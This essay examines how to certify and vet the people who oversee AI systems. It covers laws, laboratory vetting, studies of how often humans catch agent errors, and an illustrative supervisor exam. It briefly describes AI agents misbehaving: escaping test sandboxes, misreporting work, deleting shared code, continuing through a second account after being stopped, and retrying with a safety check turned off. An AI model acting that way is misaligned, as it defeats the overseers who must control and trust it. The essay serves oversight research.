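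| EU AI Act, Article 26 | People who oversee high-risk systems in use | No | Whatever is "necessary" |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders of autonomous weapons | Left to the armed services | Yes |
| California's vehicle-testing rules | Test drivers and remote operators | Only the ordinary driving test | Yes, run by the company |
| California's Assembly Bill 1405 | AI auditors | No | No |

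Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Since July, amendments in the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) have required companies only to take measures to support that understanding. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers don't have to guarantee that every employee reaches a certain level. A company could therefore comply by offering a good course, even if the person running its most dangerous system learned nothing from it.

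The EU's lawmakers argued that a strict duty wouldn't suit every company and would burden small ones in particular. This argument is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot but not for companies that train the world's most capable models, and the law could have kept the stricter duty for those companies.

Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding, but they cover only "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the organisation decides what counts as necessary.

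Article 14 also contains a version of the two-person rule. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, the user generally can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

These duties haven't started yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Until then, only Article 4, the weakest of the three, is in effect.

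Even the later duties won't cover most of the people involved in the 2026 incidents. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and it excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines an "operator" as a supplier, user, importer or similar body, which is usually a company, so the duties on operators don't apply to the employee who launches a test.

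Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must train them to understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching it on and off. The directive doesn't specify an exam or a pass mark, so each service has to set its own standard. The Air Force's experience with missileers suggests that leaving the standard to the service can work badly, even for a weapon it has operated for decades.

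California's rules for automated vehicles come closest to certification. A company must identify its test drivers to the state. Each driver must have held an ordinary licence for three years, have a nearly clean record and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years, and complete the company's training. Remote operators, who monitor vehicles with nobody at the wheel, also need a driving licence and company training, and in 2025 the state proposed more detailed requirements for them. But a driving test doesn't show whether someone can stay alert for hours while a machine drives, which was the problem in the Uber crash.

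Germany's 2022 rules went further and required the people who supervise driverless vehicles to have an engineering or technician's qualification. However, an engineering degree may not make anyone better at noticing a rare emergency.

California's Assembly Bill 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors, who check other organisations' systems. Under its 2025 text, auditors must enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and the public can report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to find out who did a bad audit, but it doesn't test auditors' competence before they do one.

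### How laboratories vet people

Without a licensing system, AI companies decide for themselves whom to trust. Most of what they publish on this is about limiting access. In May 2025 Anthropic said that two people had to authorise any access to the weights of its most capable model. By August 2026 it had also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

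Anthropic's 2025 safety policy excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that its security standard at the time had to withstand. The term covered people who had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process the model weights, and these are the people a nuclear programme would vet most carefully. Anthropic did disclose this gap, and stopping a skilled insider is very expensive.

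The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, commits companies to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could access unreleased model weights. A check at hiring covers much less than the Personnel Reliability Program's continuing evaluation. It can reveal a criminal record, but not that a trusted engineer has later run into debt or been approached by a foreign government.

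Companies also let some outsiders use models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, sets out a programme for life scientists. OpenAI considers an applicant's purpose, security and internal oversight before giving access to a model that answers more questions about dangerous biology. In February 2026 it launched a similar programme for cybersecurity, in which users verify their identity. Identity checks should deter some misuse, but they don't show that users can control a powerful agent safely.

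After the break-ins, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Isolate tests from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision.
- Make sure that the task can be solved, because a model that can't solve it may look for targets elsewhere.
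- Say what is in scope, and give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the test ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor each run continuously, and stop it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

These practices address the errors in Irregular's tests well, but they are rules for running a test and don't include a way to find out whether the person running it is competent. Anthropic similarly required staff to have every repaired training task re-certified before using it again, but its account doesn't mention certifying the staff.

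Outside evaluators have to vet their own people too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, checks the backgrounds and references of new hires, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). In one-to-one training, a colleague asks new staff probing questions so that they can practise keeping information confidential. METR warns them that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information, which is the mistake the NRC's proctor made by ruling out candidates' guesses. The mock questioning is a small performance test, closer to the methods used for reactor operators than anything in the laws above.

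METR's staff will need this training. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six of them company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. This access and freedom to publish should make it easier to check the company's claims about its safeguards, most of which outsiders have had to take on trust. The arrangement also means that six more people could leak or misuse what they see.

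## Designing a certification for AI operators

Most published proposals for AI licensing would license companies to train or sell powerful AI, or approve models for release, and leave decisions about staff to their employers. A licence for individual staff would work like a reactor operator's.

### Licences for companies and models

In 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Congress to create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also told senators that the country needed licensing, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that would depend on risk management, testing and incident reports.

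Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, explains how each stage could require a separate licence. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A licence holder might have to run a programme against insider threats, the closest he comes to regulating individual staff. RAND has outlined three other arrangements. A government could enforce security standards, it could authorise developers to supply federal agencies, or an industry group could certify companies that comply.

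All of these licences would assess the organisation, so a company could hold every one and still have an engineer who connects a test to the internet by mistake.

### Licences for people

The most direct proposal for licensing people is an "AI driver's licence", posted on an internet forum. Anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would first take a course of about 5 to 12 hours on ethics and safety and pass an exam, probably online. An international standards body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and AI companies would check that their users had one. The scheme would have a single class of licence and no background check.

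Despite its name, this licence doesn't include the equivalent of a driving test. The proposal also expects the cheapest and most convenient licences to be the most successful, so issuers would have an incentive to set easy exams. The licence is meant to prevent misuse by customers and deliberately doesn't cover developers, so it would do little about the people who train and test models.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) comes closest to proposing a Personnel Reliability Program for AI laboratories. It recommends that staff who handle model weights or other sensitive material undergo checks adapted from government security clearances, which look into finances, foreign contacts, drug use and mental health treatment. A higher clearance would give access to more sensitive systems, but people would still see only what their work required. Companies would keep monitoring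 staff and vet them again periodically or when their access changed significantly.

The authors acknowledge that strict vetting could slow research and put off talented applicants. The leaders and experts they consulted ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their ten most important priorities. Several of the authors work for Irregular, the testing company involved in the 2026 break-ins, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of the paper's other recommendations. Vetting is sensible for people who could steal a model, although a clearance doesn't show whether they are good at their jobs. But a laboratory that held therapy against its staff would give them the same reason pilots have to hide their problems.

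### What critics say

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) argues against licensing companies. Its author is a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million radio licences. In his experience, licences keep out competitors, and their holders gradually turn rules meant to serve the public into protection for their own businesses. He also expects people to avoid AI licensing by using free models, much as pirate radio stations avoid broadcast licences. He prefers standards that apply to everyone, enforced by a new agency.

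His point about competition applies less to a licence for people, because a new company could hire certified staff. But cost could still favour large companies. Suppose a simulator and a stock of test material cost $1 million a year. A company with 100 certified operators would pay $10,000 per operator, while a start-up with five would pay $200,000. A regulator could prevent this by building the material once and sharing it.

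Free models limit what any licence can achieve. A certification for laboratory staff wouldn't affect someone running one at home, but it would cover the people who work with the most capable models before anyone else can use them. Some opponents also expect licensing exams to test a committee's arbitrary rules instead of expertise. Exam writers can reduce this risk by starting from a task analysis.

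False assurance is harder to deal with. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking an agent that uses a web browser. In one task of the first study, people and the agent tried to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then redesigned the display of the agent's work. People found errors faster with the new display but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A certificate could similarly give managers false confidence in supervisors who can't do the job.

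### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

The largest recent experiment on supervising agents suggests that people are bad at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

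Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only the person or only the check blocked, so the full breakdown follows:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

People refused about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 percent of those it wrongly allowed. Together, people and the check would have stopped 89.6 percent of the commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the check alone.

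Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and didn't know what the study measured. A supervisor assigned to look for dangerous commands would probably do much better. But Anthropic's customers have their own work at stake, and they approve 97 percent of requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, though the company suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

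The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Even early on they missed about five out of six, so fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people try to check an agent's work. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In two of the tasks the fault was silent, meaning the code passed the automatic tests provided. People fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results.

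People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 did their main checks produce evidence that could have revealed the fault, and in five of those they misread it. Someone checking a billing program, for instance, might rerun the example they had been given when only a refund would have exposed the mistake. In 79 percent of the failures, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

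Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Skill helps more than familiarity with AI

Much of the other evidence comes from medicine, where researchers study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this bias in physicians who used ChatGPT for diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and that the physicians were already trained in AI. One group got advice without errors,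 and the other got advice that included errors.

AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reported that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent and the other group scored 14 points lower. The physicians were free to ignore the advice. The result shows that training in AI doesn't remove the bias, but it doesn't show whether training reduces it, because every physician had been trained.

Knowing the subject seems to help more. In an earlier experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial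 Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more advanced trainees resisted bad advice much better, though only 20 residents took part.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern among programmers. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference. Supervisors may therefore need a general course on AI, such as the one for the AI driver's licence, less than they need training in the work they supervise.

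Working conditions can also affect how well operators catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An exam can't do much about that, but an employer can make stopping an agent as easy as approving its next action.

People also can't easily tell when AI is misleading them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. The AI improved the accuracy of 65 students and reduced that of 26. Both groups rated it as more influential than the other students did, so the students seemed to notice that it had changed their minds but not whether it had helped. A certifying body therefore has to test supervisors on faults it already knows about, rather than ask them how well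 they are doing.

### An illustrative exam for agent supervisors

The following design is an illustration that no regulator or laboratory uses, and a real certifying body would have to justify its numbers. It is for an agent supervisor, who watches running agents at an AI laboratory, decides on the actions that an automated monitor refers to a person, and can stop any run. The supervisor has to work while the agents are running because some agent mistakes can't be undone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes this argument against checking only the finished output.

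The task list determines both the written exam and the faults that examiners plant in the simulator:

| Task | Written questions | Example of a planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Check permissions and connections before a run | 10 | A test that should be offline can reach the internet |
| Decide whether an action is within the agent's instructions | 14 | Told to "cancel my job", the agent picks the job with the most similar name |
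| Compare the agent's report with what it did | 10 | The agent reports adding three items but added two |
| Judge who an action affects and whether it can be undone | 8 | Asked to tidy up, the agent starts deleting code that other people share |
| Stop a run and confirm that it has stopped | 6 | A stopped agent carries on through a second account |
| Report problems and hand over to the next shift | 4 | The handover notes leave out a paused agent |
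| Know the weaknesses of the current model and monitor | 8 | After failing a safety check, the agent tries again with the check turned off |

The cancelled job, the deleted code and the skipped safety check come from examples that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log for *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The miscounted items resemble a mistake in the browser study, where the agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

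The written exam has 60 multiple-choice questions, and a panel of experienced supervisors sets the pass mark by the Angoff method. Candidates also take a practical test in the agents' field of work, such as programming, because skill in the field seems to protect people from automation bias. A typical question might be:

*An engineer asks an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a program. The agent is about to delete 14 branches from a server that the whole team uses. Nobody has changed them for six months. What should the supervisor do?*

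- A. Approve the deletion, because the engineer asked for it.
- B. Approve the deletion, because nobody is using the branches.
- C. Pause the agent and ask the engineer which branches to delete.
- D. Stop the agent and report an attack on the server.

The answer is C, because the engineer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Option A treats a vague request as permission, and B assumes that old work is worthless. Option D is included because people soon stop listening to supervisors who treat every misunderstanding as an attack.

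The simulator test takes two days. The candidate makes 240 decisions about recorded agent runs, with about four minutes for each, and 24 of the runs contain a planted fault. At least half of the faults are ones that the automated monitor missed, because a laboratory needs people to catch those. Many faults come after a long series of correct actions, when people are least suspicious. Each day ends with an emergency in which the candidate must stop a run, cancel the agent's passwords and confirm that it can't continue.

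To pass, a candidate must miss at most one of the 24 faults, stop at most 10 of the 216 harmless actions, and handle both emergencies correctly. The limit on stopping harmless actions fails anyone who catches every fault by stopping everything.

A supervisor who catches 99 percent of such faults would meet the first requirement about 98 percent of the time. One who catches 90 percent would meet it 29 percent of the time, and one who catches 80 percent would meet it about 3 percent of the time. The test is good at rejecting people who are clearly unfit, but a pass doesn't prove that someone catches 95 percent of such faults.

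### Why it takes 59 faults

To claim with 95 percent confidence that a supervisor catches at least 95 percent of faults, examiners need to plant 59 faults and see the supervisor catch all of them. This number comes from the formula for simulator scenarios. A supervisor who catches exactly 95 percent of faults has a 5.1 percent chance of catching 58 in a row and a 4.8 percent chance of catching 59, which is below the 5 percent that the confidence level allows.

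This rule is harsh on good supervisors. Someone who catches 99 percent of faults has only a 55 percent chance of catching 59 in a row. Examiners can support the same claim while allowing a few misses if they plant more faults:

| Planted faults | Misses allowed | Chance that a 99 percent supervisor passes | Shifts needed at two faults a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30 |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 47 |
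| 124 | 2 | 87% | 62 |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 91 |

The examiners have to choose a row before they start. If they planned on 59 faults but let anyone who missed one continue to 93, a supervisor who catches only 95 percent of faults would pass about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

A simulator test with this many planted faults would take far too long if the faults were as rare as they should be. Examiners can plant them during ordinary work instead, as airports do with false images of weapons. This is much safer with AI agents than in a reactor control room. Anthropic's researchers, for example, changed only the text of a request, so nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it. If a supervisor wrongly stops a healthy agent, someone can usually restart it.

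In this design, a new supervisor works beside a certified colleague for 62 shifts, or about three months. The supervisor makes 100 decisions a shift, two of them on planted faults, and gets full certification if they miss no more than two of the 124 planted faults. The claim that the supervisor catches at least 95 percent of faults holds only if the planted faults resemble real ones and the supervisor can't recognise them as fakes.

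Perhaps hardly anyone would pass. Even the advanced programmers in the silent-fault study fixed only 57 percent of the faults, although they were under less pressure to be careful than a certified supervisor would be. Examiners could choose a lower standard, such as catching 14 faults without a miss, which would support a claim that a candidate catches at least 80 percent. But they should publish whatever rate they can support, because if trained supervisors catch 60 percent of faults, the laboratory needs to know that before it relies on them.

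### Vetting and workload

An agent supervisor who wanted to do harm could ignore alarms but couldn't copy a model without access to its weights. The vetting could therefore resemble the Personnel Reliability Program's controlled level, with a background investigation, continuing evaluation, and a new check whenever the person's access changes. Anyone who could also reach the weights or switch off the monitor would need the stricter critical level, and switching off the monitor would require two people to agree. A supervisor who was ill or under severe stress could step aside temporarily without losing the certification.

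The certificate would be valid only while the operator made no more than 100 decisions a shift and switched to other work after every 50. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex, and that people may eventually lose the skills needed to supervise. The interval of 50 decisions is a guess based on Anthropic's figures, and the planted faults would show whether it was short enough.

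### Retesting when the model changes

A reactor exam can use the same task list for years because the plant, its procedures and its likely faults change slowly. AI models can change within months. Of this exam's 60 questions, 52 don't depend on which model is running, so they would still be usable after a model change. The planted faults are a bigger problem, because examiners collect them from earlier models and a new model may fail in ways they haven't seen.

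A new model can also change how much supervision is needed, even if it seems about as good as the old one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. For both to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. At 300 tasks per shift, that would be about 118 reviews for the first system and 89 for the second, so a supervisor limited to 100 reviews per shift could handle only the second.

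Suppose a laboratory introduces a new model every three months. The two ways of scheduling the two-day simulator test then compare as follows:

| | Once a year | At each new model |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing a year | 2 | 8 |
| Time spent supervising models the person hasn't been tested on | About 9 months in 12 | None, if the test comes first |
| Forgetting, if the model stays the same | Found within a year | Not found |

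Testing supervisors at each new model is better while models change this often, and eight days a year is reasonable for such an important job. In this design, supervisors therefore retake the simulator test at each major change to the model, the monitor or their tools, and at least once a year in case a model stays in use for longer. They also retake it after missing a real incident.

The laboratory would have an obvious reason to call a major change minor. To check whether a change was major, it could first test ten supervisors on detecting the new model's faults, with 24 faults each. Their combined detection rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, or somewhat more if some supervisors were much better than others. If the rate had clearly fallen, everyone would retake the test.

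Retesting can't fully solve the timing problem, because a new supervisor needs about three months to face 124 planted faults at work. By the time the laboratory has good evidence about that person, the model may have changed, so the laboratory has to assume that someone who supervised the last model well will also supervise the next one well.

The job can change just as quickly. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began turning on the automated check by default in new sessions of its coding agent for most of its individual and team plans. The agent now asks a person to approve its actions mainly when it can't make progress, for example after the check has blocked it three times in a row. If someone on one of these plans had earned a certificate in July for approving routine commands, that job would have largely disappeared by September. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes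 to working systems themselves, so certification would be most useful for that review.

### When the AI is better than its supervisor

Certification can't give people abilities that nobody has. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. An exam that picked the best diagnosticians might have raised the physicians' scores, but even an excellent diagnostician can make the result worse by overruling a more accurate model.

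Help from AI doesn't easily solve this problem. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people searched the web to check long answers from the language model GPT-4, and some also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate them. The paper concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help judges who know that a system is usually right.

But supervisors don't need to be better than the agent at many of their tasks. Someone who couldn't design a drug can still notice that an agent is sending the design to an outside server, or that it has found a password nobody gave it. The testers in Anthropic's study could presumably have understood most of the dangerous commands if they had read them carefully. Certification could help a lot with such failures of attention, because examiners can select people who stay alert and employers can limit how many decisions each person makes.

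Planted faults also let examiners set questions that they couldn't answer themselves. An examiner who changes one step in a correct mathematical proof knows where the mistake is, even if they could never have found it. The test can show whether supervisors find such mistakes, though only the kinds that an examiner thinks to plant. If supervisors can't find them, the laboratory shouldn't certify anyone to approve that work. It could still certify supervisors to control what the agent can access and to stop the agent.
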